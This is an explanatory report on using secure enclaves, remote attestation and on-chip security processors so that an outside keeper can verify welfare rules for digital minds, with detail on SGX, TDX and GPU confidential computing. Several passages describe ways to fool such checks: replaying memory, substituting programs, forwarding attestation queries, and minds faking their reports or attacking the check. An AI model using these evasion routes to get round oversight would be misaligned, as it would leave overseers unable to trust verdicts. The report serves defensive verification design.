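# Secure enclaves and hardware roots of trust for enforcing welfare rules in self-governing digital communities

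## Why would anyone put a welfare check inside a community's computers?

A secure enclave is a part of a computer designed so that the computer's own operator can supply it with data and electricity but cannot read or change the program inside. If it works as designed, the chip can also sign a statement identifying that program. Cloud companies already sell enclaves to customers who don't want to trust the company with their data. A more speculative use would come in the far future, if people live in self-governing communities that each own and run their own computers, and some communities create minds on them. A body called the keeper, which may itself be a superintelligent system, enforces the few rules that the communities share. One of these rules forbids treating any created mind worse than an agreed minimum, called the welfare floor. The keeper has to find out whether a community obeys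 this rule, but nearly all the evidence is inside computers that the community owns.

A created mind is one that somebody has made and runs as software, and that can fare well or badly. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a mind can exist. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that it can. In their view, mental states depend on the right structure of computation and not on the material that carries it out, so a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and some AI systems built quite differently from brains could be too. This is one of many tentative propositions in the paper, and they name John Searle among those whose view they reject. Searle held that running a program is never enough to make a mind. If he was right, a welfare floor for software may well protect nobody. The case for a welfare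 check therefore depends on Bostrom and Shulman being right, or likely enough to be right that people would legislate on the possibility.

### Mistreatment without witnesses

Suppose a community has 10,000 accelerators, the specialised processors on which AI systems run, and each performs 10^15 operations per second. Assume that one human-like mind also needs 10^15 operations per second, though nobody knows the true figure. The community could then run at most 10,000 minds at once, and together they would live through 10,000 years of experience every calendar year, or a little more than one year every hour. If an inspector visited once a month, about 830 years of experience would pass between visits. If the community secretly set aside 1% of its accelerators, it could still show her 9,900 minds while the other hundred machines produced a century of unseen experience every year.

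Who lives through that century depends on how fast each mind runs. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of the computation, so if an operator could spread the work of running one mind over all hundred machines, that mind would live through the whole hundred years in one calendar year.

Copying makes matters worse. On Bostrom and Shulman's account, two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. An operator can also restore a saved mind and put it through the same afternoon again and again, each time with no memory of the last. Making another mind is about as easy as copying a file, which is why Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write of mass-produced minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions in the field, raises the prospect of a very rapid population explosion if developers have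 some incentive to build conscious systems. In the example, the hardware caps the population at 10,000 at any one moment but doesn't limit how many minds the community starts, deletes and replaces in a year.

People can mistreat a digital mind without meaning to be cruel. The short story *Lena* (2021), by qntm, is written as a dry encyclopaedia entry, in the style of software documentation, about a scan of one man's brain. The scan becomes a standard file that people copy far beyond the man's control, start up, put to work and switch off. The story is horrifying because the scan's users find all this ordinary. *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019) also includes unintended harm in its classification of suffering inside simulated worlds. The owner of a world may cause suffering on purpose or without realising it, and some suffering arises without the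 owner's involvement, as when a mind is bored because time runs at a different rate for it.

Abuse of digital minds would be harder to detect than abuse of animals in a locked shed. A shed is small, animals make noise, and neighbours talk, whereas a hall of computers draws power and gives off heat in much the same way whether the minds it runs are contented or tormented. Bostrom and Shulman write that owners could create, imprison, mistreat, copy or murder digital minds invisibly, "all within a computer", and that society may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. They also discuss mind crime, a notion Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An advanced AI might create other minds within its own thinking, for instance by imagining them in enough detail, and mistreat them there. An inspector guarding against this would have to look inside the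 AI's private thoughts.

Iain M. Banks's science fiction novel *Surface Detail* (2010) illustrates the position this puts an outsider in. Some civilisations in the book record the minds of their dead and send those they condemn to virtual hells, simulated places of torture. Others want to abolish the hells, and the two sides have agreed to settle the dispute through a simulated war. According to Gizmodo's *In Iain M. Banks’ Surface Detail, a real war over virtual Hells*, the politicians of one planet deny that their hell exists, so two academics, Prin and Chay, smuggle themselves in, planning to return and testify. Prin gets out, but Chay is trapped there and goes mad. Abigail Nussbaum writes in her Strange Horizons review that politicians who favour the hells then try to sway Prin by promising to release Chay.

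So the proof consists of one traumatised witness, over whom the government has leverage. Searching for the machines would also have been difficult. An industrialist on another world has spent a century collecting contracts to host other peoples' hells, and readers learn only late in the book that about 70% of all hells run on hardware on his country estate. A search of the condemning society's own computers would not have found those hells. The opponents of the hells, who are losing the simulated war, first try to hack it and then plot to destroy the computers that run the hells. That would stop the torture, but it would also end any mind stored only on those computers.

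### What the parties fear from one another

A community that values self-rule has good reasons not to let the keeper open any machine and read what is in it. Bostrom and Shulman do think that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing minds, and that this includes monitoring privately owned computers. But reading a created mind completely is the same operation as copying it. Where the software is a person, Bostrom and Shulman observe, piracy can amount to kidnapping, and a state whose wealth consists largely of what its minds know could lose that wealth in a single theft. A keeper with full access could also start enforcing other rules, so a community that had agreed to one rule about cruelty might find itself subject to a whole moral code. Bostrom and Shulman list minimum wages, gambling and prostitution laws, and drug prohibitions among the laws that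 might one day reach inside computers.

The community's own minds could also threaten it. They could outvote the other members. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. A mind with a grievance or an ambition could also file a false complaint that leads the keeper to act against the whole community.

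The keeper expects a guilty community to hide minds, tamper with the inspection or fake the result. It also cannot rely on asking the minds how they are. Ziesche and Yampolskiy point out that a mind can deliberately fake its behaviour, including what it reports about itself, and that even a system with no feelings might present itself as suffering. Bostrom and Shulman worry more about the opposite error of believing mistreated minds that say they are content. A maker can engineer a mind to consent to misery, or copy one unusually compliant individual into "an enormous exploited underclass".

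The created minds have the most to lose, but they have the least say because the community controls the power switch, their backups and the means to edit them. The keeper is the only outside help they can hope for. Yet its inspections expose their thoughts to a stranger, and if it finds a violation, it may punish the community by shutting down the machines they live on. Bostrom and Shulman also note that AI could make institutions extremely stable by copying minds committed to enforcing them, and that this would work as well for tyranny as for minority rights. The created minds may find it hard to tell which of these their keeper serves.

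### The proposal

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind with full access to the private machine. It would report whether criminal activity is taking place, then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be open so that all parties could verify how it works. In principle, this lets an outsider learn whether a crime is taking place and nothing else. But published code shows only what the inspector would do if it ran unaltered. The keeper still has to trust the owner that this program ran, rather than a lookalike, and that the message "no crime here" came from the inspector. If the inspector runs on a computer brought in from outside, the owner has to trust the keeper that the memories are gone.

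The proposal is to put an enclave in every accelerator on which a community runs minds, and to run the welfare check inside it. The check is a program that all parties have read and agreed on. It would examine the minds running on that machine, compare their welfare with the welfare floor, and produce a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". The chip would sign the verdict with a secret key that the community cannot copy. The signed verdict would go to the keeper, and the check would erase everything else it had collected. The proposal rests on three claims: that the check runs as agreed, that nothing but the verdict leaves the enclave, and that nobody can forge the verdict.

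If nothing ensures that the agreed check runs, a community can substitute a milder program and pass every time. The minds would then be worse off than with no check, because a pass would end further inquiry. If the check reveals more than its verdict, the community has in effect let in the inspector it refused. The community would also be tempted to forge a pass, and a keeper looking for an excuse to intervene would be tempted to forge a fail. Even an honest verdict reveals a little information, and someone who can keep changing the question can learn a great deal from many verdicts. Limiting the output to a verdict therefore protects the community only while the question stays fixed.

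The parties must also agree on who writes the check. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with treaty bots, AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. The two sides could build the bot together, but this fails if one side cannot spot a trap the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less sophisticated side could design the bot and the more sophisticated side could inspect it, but this fails if the less sophisticated side cannot build a good enough bot. The second arrangement looks much safer for a community of ordinary ability dealing with a superintelligent keeper, but it is possible only if a welfare check is simple enough for the community to write.

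Someone may already have published this whole combination for created minds. Its parts come from hardware security, research in AI governance on how rivals could verify each other's computing, and the small literature on digital minds. In that literature, the closest proposal to the welfare check, apart from Bostrom and Shulman's forgetful inspector, is Ziesche and Yampolskiy's proposed policy for personal simulated universes. They would build indicators of suffering into the computing substrate and require the human mind living in each universe to perceive them. When the indicators reach a threshold, that mind must stop whatever is causing the suffering, and if it does not, the system could stop the activity automatically. Like the welfare check, this policy measures suffering where it happens, but it sends the readings to the possible abuser and does not explain how an outsider could know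 that the indicators are switched on. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks how a digital person could stay safe from whoever owns the hardware.

The 2026 essay *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* makes a strong ethical case for not creating digital minds until people know how to treat them decently, and suggests taxes, liability and licensing as ways to discourage their creation short of a ban. This advice comes late for a world in which communities already run such minds. Following it would not remove the need to look inside computers either, since a keeper would have to examine the same machines to be sure a community had created no minds.

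### The test itself

The largest gap in the proposal is that nobody can yet write the welfare check, because there is no agreement on which systems can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman report considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. They recommend that digital minds spend the overwhelming portion of their subjective time above a "zero point" of well-being and no time far below it, provided that one can make sense of a zero point. This is close to what a welfare floor would require. According to the essay on prevention, efforts to evaluate AI systems for markers of moral patiency (signs that a system matters morally for its own sake) are at an early stage. The candidate markers include embodiment, continual learning and certain kinds of recurrent processing, and theories of consciousness differ on which of them count.

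Ziesche and Yampolskiy are more hopeful. They argue that everything inside a computer can be measured precisely and constantly, so if digital minds can feel pain, there must be quantitative indicators of it. Their point about measurement is fair, and it is an advantage over a doctor, who has to infer pain from reflexes and brain scans. But we could have a complete record of a mind's states and still not know which of them hurt. We may not even be able to tell where one mind ends and another begins. Ziesche and Yampolskiy quote Brian Tomasik's suggestion that a blissful simulated person might contain subroutines that suffer, and that the operating system underneath might contain some too, but their own policy does not cover subroutines.

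Even if the theorists agreed, people would still build systems to pass a test once it had consequences. The prevention essay anticipates developers exploiting loopholes in the definition of a marker, or suppressing the signs that would let others detect it, and it calls for measures against gaming alongside any incentives.

Judging the hardware requires setting the philosophical dispute aside, so the rest of this report assumes that a usable welfare test exists. The test is a program that, given full and truthful access to a mind's state, determines whether that mind is above the floor, reliably enough that the keeper and the community have agreed to be bound by the result. This assumption doesn't settle whether a community can hide other minds from the program or give it false data about the ones it examines.

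## How does an enclave keep its owner out and prove what it runs?

An ordinary computer gives its owner several ways to alter a program while it runs. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes the levels of privilege at which software runs on a typical cloud machine. Applications such as web servers are at the bottom. Above them is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which shares out memory and processor time. Above the kernel is the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. At the top is a mode that motherboard makers use for tasks such as controlling the fans. Software at each level can read and change everything below it. If the welfare check were an ordinary application, the community could rewrite it from any of the three higher levels.

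An enclave is an exception to this order. The processor itself blocks access from outside, however privileged the software that attempts it.

### Isolation and memory encryption

SGX (Software Guard Extensions), Intel's original enclave design, sets aside a region of memory for enclaves. The processor blocks all access to this region from outside an enclave, including access by devices plugged into the machine. A program can enter an enclave only through special instructions. When something interrupts the enclave, the processor copies the enclave's working values into the protected region and overwrites the originals with dummy values before the operating system takes over. These protections are meant to prevent the community from reading or changing the welfare check. The operating system still decides how much memory the enclave gets and when it runs, so the community can deny the check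 memory or running time, or switch it off.

These rules apply inside the processor, but most of a computer's memory is on separate chips, and someone with the right tools can tap the wires in between. The processor therefore encrypts data on its way out and decrypts it on its way back. In Intel's current chips, the hardware makes the key by mixing a random number, fused into each chip at the factory, with a value that changes at each restart, and no software can read the key (Intel, 2026). Data is unencrypted inside the processor, so the access rules have to keep enclaves apart there. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that SGX relies on these rules and that all its enclaves share one memory key.

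Encryption also leaves the pattern of memory traffic visible. In *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, Gueron (2016) describes the encryption hardware in early SGX chips and states that an observer can learn which addresses the processor writes to and when, and that hiding this was never a goal.

### Measurement

The keeper also has to know which program the community loaded into the enclave. It can find out with a cryptographic hash function, written H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. An SGX processor hashes a program while loading it and finalises the hash, called the enclave's measurement, when the enclave is ready to run.

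A computer or a virtual machine with a whole operating system starts up in stages. On a physical machine, a small program built permanently into the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel starts the applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and adds the hash to a register M. Software cannot write to this register directly. It can only extend it, by the rule

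M' = H(M || H(component))

where || means joining two strings end to end. If M starts at zero, then after the firmware it is H(0 || H(firmware)). The bootloader's hash then goes in on top of that value, and so on. The final value depends on every component and on their order.

This works because the machine records each stage's hash before running that stage. Suppose the community installs a doctored bootloader. Once running, it could record a false hash for the kernel it loads next. But its own hash was already in the register before it started, and nobody can remove that hash without restarting the machine.

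The keeper also needs to know which value of M to expect. It can get this by compiling the agreed source code itself, if the same source always produces the same program file. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that such reproducible builds are not yet the norm, because many build processes produce small differences between runs.

None of this stops the community from running whatever it likes. It only means that a different program produces a different measurement.

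### Keys and certificates

A measurement is a number, and the community could send the keeper a false one, so the chip signs each measurement it takes. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

According to Johnson and colleagues, the chain of keys in Intel's server processors starts with a secret in the chip's fuses called the provisioning root key. Intel keeps a copy of this key. Both the chip and Intel can use it to derive a certification key unique to that processor, and Intel publishes a certificate for this second key. A special enclave on the machine creates an attestation key, and another enclave signs it with the certification key. The attestation key then signs the reports.

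The keeper follows this chain in reverse, from the report to the attestation key, then to the certification key, and then to Intel's root key, which it has to accept on trust. The operator can download certificates in bulk and store them, so even a remote community would not have to contact Intel for every report. The whole chain still depends on Intel, because anyone who can issue its certificates could certify a key that belongs to no real chip.

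### One exchange, step by step

In simplified form, an attestation is a signature over four values:

attestation = Sign_AK(M, v, n, d)

AK is the attestation key, M the measurement, v the chip's firmware version, n a fresh random number from whoever asked for the report, and d data the enclave has chosen. Products arrange these fields differently, but the idea is the same.

Suppose one of the 10,000 accelerators in the example can produce such reports. The keeper wants to give the welfare check a secret random seed that determines when, over the coming month, the check will examine the mind on that accelerator. If the community knew these times in advance, it could treat the mind well only at those times.

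The keeper sends the random number n and a value g^a, where g is a publicly known number and a is a secret the keeper has just made up. The arithmetic is chosen so that nobody can feasibly work back from g^a to a. The enclave makes up its own secret b and computes g^b. It puts a hash of g^a and g^b into d, has the hardware sign the report, and sends the report back with g^b. The keeper then checks five things.

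1. The signature is valid, and the certificates lead from the attestation key to the maker's root key. Otherwise the community could have invented a key and signed the report itself.
2. The firmware version v is one without known holes. A genuine chip with outdated firmware may be leaking its secrets, and with a stolen attestation key the community could forge reports.
3. The measurement M matches the agreed welfare check and not some milder program.
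4. The number n is the one that the keeper has just sent, so the report isn't an old one from a time when the machine was honest.
5. The data d matches g^a and g^b. If it didn't, the community might have replaced the enclave's g^b with a value of its own in order to read whatever came next.

The keeper computes g^(ab) only at this point. The enclave can compute the same number, but an eavesdropper cannot. The keeper uses it as a key to encrypt the seed, then sends the encrypted seed to the enclave.

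The enclave must receive its secret at the end because it starts without one. Costan and Devadas point out that the operator's software loads the enclave and so has access to every byte of its initial contents. Once the enclave has a secret, it can encrypt the secret and store it on an ordinary disk. The encryption key is tied to both the chip and the enclave's measurement, so a different program on the same chip cannot decrypt the secret.

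The enclave can use the same exchange to set up a key for signing verdicts. It creates a new key pair and includes the public half in d. The keeper can then recognise verdicts from that enclave without asking for a full report each time. Since the keeper never learns the secret half, it cannot use that key to forge a "fail". The keeper would have to repeat the exchange with each of the 10,000 accelerators, because a report covers only the chip that signed it.

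### What the products isolate

Today's products differ mainly in how much software they put on the protected side. All of that software is part of the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. For a while this base shrank. Costan and Devadas write that attestations from the original TPM, an earlier trusted-computing design, covered all the software on a computer. Intel's TXT reduced the coverage to the code inside a virtual machine, and SGX reduced it further, to the private data and the code that works on it.

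Confidential virtual machines have reversed the trend. They protect a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. Gloria Z explains that they appeal to developers because they can run mostly ordinary software, whereas early SGX had little memory and needed programs written specially for it.

| Product | What it isolates | Trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program, or part of one | Smallest: the processor and its firmware, the enclaves that handle attestation, and the protected program |
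| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Large: the processor, an Intel software module that manages the protected machines, and a full guest operating system with everything on it |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Large: the processor and its security firmware, and a full guest operating system with everything on it |
| NVIDIA confidential computing mode (H100) | Work on a graphics processor (GPU), and its link to a confidential virtual machine | Largest: the GPU and its firmware, plus the whole base of the virtual machine that controls it |

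The first row involves much less code than the others. A program written for SGX can be quite short, while the kernel of a mainstream operating system contains millions of lines of code, including device drivers, file systems and networking code that all run with high privilege. A flaw in any of these could give the community a way into the enclave. Gloria Z describes how companies reduce this risk by building a minimal system with no remote login, no package manager and no other way to change the software after it starts. They would prefer to remove the kernel too, but the GPU needs a driver that depends on it.

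NVIDIA's mode comes closest to what the proposal requires, since it protects work on an accelerator. The GPU has its own attestation key and certificate chain. At startup, software in the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted link to the GPU. It can also bundle the GPU's report with the virtual machine's own for the outside verifier. The keeper then has to trust the makers of both the CPU and the GPU. Gloria Z considers this technology less mature than the equivalent for CPUs.

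### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Protecting memory involves three separate guarantees. Confidentiality means someone who reads the memory learns nothing about its contents. Integrity means nobody can change the contents without the processor detecting it. Freshness means the processor always gets back the latest version it wrote.

Processors usually protect integrity with a tag, a short number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from the data and its address. The processor stores a tag with each piece of data and recomputes it when reading the data. This catches altered data but not old data put back at the same address. Suppose the check writes "above the floor" at some address on Monday, and the community copies the encrypted entry and its tag. On Tuesday the check writes "below the floor" at the same address, and the community puts Monday's pair back. The tag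 is genuine, so the processor accepts it, and the enclave reads Monday's result. This is a replay attack, which *SecDDR*, by Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, defines as replacing both data and tag with an earlier pair from the same address.

Replay can also undermine attestation. Gueron describes an attacker who loads a forged enclave and records its encrypted memory. The attacker then loads the legitimate program, lets the processor measure it, and swaps in a piece of the recording. Without protection against replay, the forged code would run under the legitimate program's measurement.

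Early SGX prevented this with an integrity tree. Each block of data has a counter that changes with every write, and the tag covers both the block and its counter, so an old tag doesn't match the current counter. The counters are also stored in outside memory, where an attacker could roll them back too. The processor therefore groups the counters and gives each group its own tag and counter. It repeats this level by level until the top counters are few enough to keep on the chip. To roll back one block unnoticed, an attacker would have to roll back every counter above it, including one on the chip that they can't change.

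In the chips that Gueron describes, each group has eight counters, and 4 kilobytes on the chip can guard a region of 128 megabytes. Programs can use 96 megabytes of that region, and most of the rest holds counters and tags. A single wrong tag locks up the memory and forces a restart with new keys, so an attacker gets only one guess at a 56-bit tag per restart. Gueron estimates that a correct guess would take about two million years on average, even if each restart took only a millisecond.

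This protection adds memory traffic. Reading one 64-byte block can take six memory accesses instead of one, although the processor avoids many of these by keeping recently used counters in its cache. Gueron, who worked at Intel, measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, averaging 5.5%, on a Go-playing benchmark program with ten different inputs. The test was favourable because the entire program fitted into the protected region.

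Johnson and colleagues, also at Intel, explain that each additional level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight but adds a memory access. Going from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes would take four more levels, and at the same proportions, counters, tags and the gaps between them would take up about 128 gigabytes. For its server chips, Intel removed the tree and switched to a simpler form of encryption. As a result, the protected memory grew from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor, according to an Intel support page.

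A human-like mind might well need this much memory or more. Storing one byte for each of the roughly 100 trillion synapses in a human brain would take 100 terabytes, about a million times what early SGX could hold.

Intel did keep the protections against software. The tree had caught attempts to reach protected memory through a second address for the same location, so Johnson and colleagues needed another defence. The new design marks memory lines written by an enclave, and outside software that reads such a line gets a fixed value instead. At startup, firmware also checks for overlapping addresses within the protected region.

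But the memory lost both integrity and freshness protection against someone with physical access to it. According to Intel's 2026 paper, the basic mode of SGX and TDX currently provides no integrity against physical attacks. A stronger mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, adds a short tag to each line of memory. Intel rates this mode's protection against physical tampering as partial. Neither mode provides freshness against a physical attacker.

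Intel rates even confidentiality as partial here. Under the simpler encryption, the same 16 bytes at the same address always encrypt to the same pattern until the key changes. If a verdict always sat at one address and was either "pass" or "fail", someone watching the wires would see two patterns and need to identify only one to read every later verdict. Early SGX mixed the counter into the encryption, so the same value looked different each time. Software can partly compensate by adding random numbers to what it writes, but this takes extra storage.

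Summaries of the technology can easily overstate its security. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for instance, repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", though Intel does not claim this for its own chips.

Large memories can be given freshness, but this slows programs down. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues simulated a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and compared several designs with a baseline that resembles TDX and has no protection against replay. With a modern tree that groups counters by 64, programs ran at 84% of the baseline speed on average. With a tree of a type compatible with Intel's current encryption, they ran at 61%. If the accelerators in the example slowed down by as much, which is only a guess, the community could run 8,400 or 6,100 minds at full speed instead of 10,000.

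SecDDR itself proposes a faster alternative. The processor and the memory module keep matching counters and use them to disguise each tag sent between them, so a recorded tag can't be reused later. In the simulation, this was less than 1% slower than encryption alone. But it would require new memory chips with their own secret keys, and the keeper would have to trust whoever made those chips.

### What an attestation leaves open

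Even with flawless hardware, a valid attestation doesn't show that the code is right. If every reviewer of the welfare check missed a bug that makes it skip certain minds, the keeper would still receive genuine passes. The measurement can also leave out something that matters. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited a private AI service that WhatsApp runs in enclaves, gaps of this kind were a major source of the vulnerabilities it found. A program's behaviour often depends on settings it reads from elsewhere. If the welfare floor were stored in an unmeasured settings file, the community could lower it to zero without changing the measurement.

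An attestation also does not show that the program is still unaltered, because the measurement records only what the enclave contained at startup. The fresh random number proves that the report is new, but if an intruder exploits a kernel flaw an hour after startup and replaces part of the check, a new report may still contain the old measurement. The company Tinfoil narrows this gap with a measured startup program that enforces the settings and adds its findings to the signed report. The keeper could also require frequent restarts, which would give an intruder less time but would interrupt any mind running in the same enclave.

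Finally, the signature does not cover the accelerator's location. A community could therefore break the rules on one machine and forward the keeper's questions to another that follows them.

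## What would the check look like, and what has been built that resembles it?

An enclave can prove which program it started with, but someone still has to decide where to run the check relative to the minds it examines. The check could be built into the software that runs the minds, with both inside the same enclave. It could run in a separate enclave that receives copies of the minds' states from ordinary machines, or on a small security processor that monitors each accelerator from beside it. The choice affects how much the parties have to take on trust, how many minds the community can run, and how quickly a "fail" can end the mistreatment.

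### A check built into the software that runs the minds

Companies that sell private AI services already put a model and the software that runs it into one confidential virtual machine. Gloria Z suggests adding rules to that software for AI governance. For example, the software could pass every request through safety classifiers and keep a tamper-evident log of the computing resources each run used. The same software could also run a welfare check.

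Each mind would be stored on disk as an encrypted file. The community starts a confidential virtual machine with the agreed software, and the hardware signs an attestation. The key holder verifies the attestation before releasing the file's key, as Gloria Z recommends for commercial models' weights (the numbers that make up a model). The enclave then decrypts the mind and runs it on the accelerator. The check runs at times derived from the keeper's secret seed. It reads the mind's state from memory, tests it and signs a verdict. When the mind has to stop or move, the enclave encrypts the mind's latest state before writing it out.

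The check reads the same memory that the accelerator uses to compute the mind's next state, so the community cannot substitute a happier copy for the check to read.

But the parties have to trust a lot of code, including the operating system, the GPU driver and the program that runs the minds. The minds are also inside the protected area, so one that is good at programming might find a flaw and attack the check, whether to fake its own misery or because its owner told it to. Any change to the software also changes its measurement, so the community couldn't fix a bug in the program that runs its minds without asking the other parties to review it again.

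Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that language models on NVIDIA's H100 processed 4–8% less text per second in confidential mode. On the same type of GPU, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 and measured losses of only 1–3% with a careful configuration, but 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, though they ran both modes on the same machine. The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed, and they trace the slowdown to a delay each time the main processor sends work to the GPU and to the encryption of traffic between GPUs.

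If minds behaved like language models, the example community could run 9,700 to 9,900 of them at the B200's best figures and 6,000 to 7,000 at its worst. A mind spread over many accelerators would probably slow down more, because it would send more traffic between them. The check also needs computing time, and if it took 1% of each accelerator's time, it would reduce the number of minds the community could run by about another hundred.

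The check in this design can pause a mind as well as report a "fail", because it is part of the program that computes each step of the mind's life. If experience depends on computation, a paused mind feels nothing and loses only time relative to everyone else, so pausing it by mistake does limited harm. The enclave could also keep the mind encrypted until the keeper has reviewed the case. This is much harsher, because a mind that nobody ever restarts is effectively dead.

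### A separate checking enclave

Alternatively, the minds could run on ordinary accelerators at full speed. When a check is due, the machine copies a mind's state and encrypts the copy so that only the checking enclave can decrypt it. The enclave decrypts the copy, tests it, signs the verdict and erases the copy. The program inside the enclave can be fairly small, and the community can change the software that runs its minds whenever it likes.

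The attestation covers the checking program but not the origin of the data it receives, so a community could submit 10,000 slightly altered copies of one contented mind's state. To prevent this, the keeper could require the community to publish a hash of every mind's state each minute, which fixes the state without revealing it. The checking enclave would later pick a minute at random and ask for a mind's state at the start of that minute and everything the mind perceived during it. It would then run the mind for that minute and check the result against the next published hash. Gloria Z describes a similar use of enclaves to rerun randomly chosen AI workloads. Such commitments can be quick to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator of a language model commits to the full record of a run in 5.8 milliseconds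 and later reveals sampled parts of it.

One drawback of repeating the computation is that the result may differ even if the community is honest. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the rounded arithmetic AI models normally use gives slightly different answers depending on how the machine groups and orders the work, and that one changed choice can alter everything that follows. The minds would therefore have to run on software that produces exactly the same result every time.

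The other drawback applies only to minds. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that two runs contain twice as much experience as one, the mind lives through the repeated minute again, including any suffering in it. Repeating 1% of all the minds' time would occupy about 100 accelerators and add a century of experience every year.

Copying also takes time. If a mind's state fills 100 terabytes, at one byte per synapse, sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take more than two hours. Checking all 10,000 minds every day would keep about 930 such links running continuously. A check that needed only part of each state would take less time and need fewer links.

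When the check returns "fail", the checking enclave can only report the result. It does not control the accelerator that runs the mind, so the mistreatment continues until the community obeys an order to stop or the keeper intervenes.

### A security processor beside every accelerator

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could build oversight into AI hardware. One mechanism adds on-chip meters that count clock cycles or other signs of activity. A dedicated security module signs the readings with a secret key it holds. FlexHEG is the most fully developed version of the idea of using a separate processor to guard an accelerator.

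For a welfare check, the processor would sample the accelerator's memory as well as its activity, run the test and sign the verdict. The processor works alongside the accelerator, so it would hardly slow the minds down. It would also run much less software than a confidential virtual machine, so the parties would mainly have to trust the hardware and its maker.

Such a small processor may not be able to assess welfare, though. If it ran at a thousandth of the accelerator's speed, it could perform only as many operations in a day as the accelerator performs in about 86 seconds. Each mind would also be terabytes of unlabelled numbers, and the processor would depend on the community's own software to locate each mind and interpret the numbers.

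O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between counting computation, classifying what kind of work a chip is doing, and verifying details, such as whether a company ran a certain safety evaluation. They propose meters for counting and suggest enclaves for verifying details. They also warn that an operator could defeat classification by mixing in irrelevant computation or spreading the work over several data centres.

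The security processor is better suited to enforcement. Under a scheme that O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, a cryptographic key that a regulator issues and that expires after a set amount of computation. In the example, a licence for one day at full speed would cover 8.64 × 10^19 operations. After a "fail", the keeper would issue no more licences, and the accelerator would stop within a day of continuous work, whatever software the community had installed. Shorter licences would end abuse sooner, but the community would need the keeper's permission every hour or minute to keep its minds running.

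A sensible combination would run the check in the same enclave as the mind and have the security processor renew the licence only when it receives a signed "pass". The community could then keep its minds running without asking the keeper for each renewal. However, the parties would have to trust both pieces of hardware, and someone would have to build the processor into all 10,000 accelerators.

### Attestable Audits

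The closest working precedent is a system for testing language models, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). It is meant for cases where a company won't give an auditor its model because the auditor could copy it, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the company could train the model to answer them. The computer running the test may belong to a third party that neither trusts.

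A fresh enclave starts from published software, creates a key pair and includes the public key in an attestation. The company verifies the attestation and sends its model, encrypted for the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a confined area meant to stop hostile code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the system. The test produces one overall score. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test, posts it to a public log and shuts down.

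The pseudocode for this step signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. This is probably a mistake, since according to the text the signature covers the link to the score. In a welfare check, the same omission would let a community attach its own "pass" to a genuine signature.

Two more protocols apply before and after the audit. Before it, an enclave can compress a large model and certify that the small version came from the large one. Afterwards, the company can offer the audited model to the public from another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. This enclave signs each reply so that users can verify it came from the model with the published score.

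Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the confidential virtual machine. Nitro Enclaves cannot access a GPU. The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, news articles to summarise, and user messages that might provoke toxic replies. They then repeated the tests without an enclave, and with an uncompressed model on a GPU.

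| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

On the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, but it cost roughly twice as much because it needed a larger rented machine. According to the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the introduction is the ratio for the four ordinary cores. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, and the GPU measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest it could be far lower.

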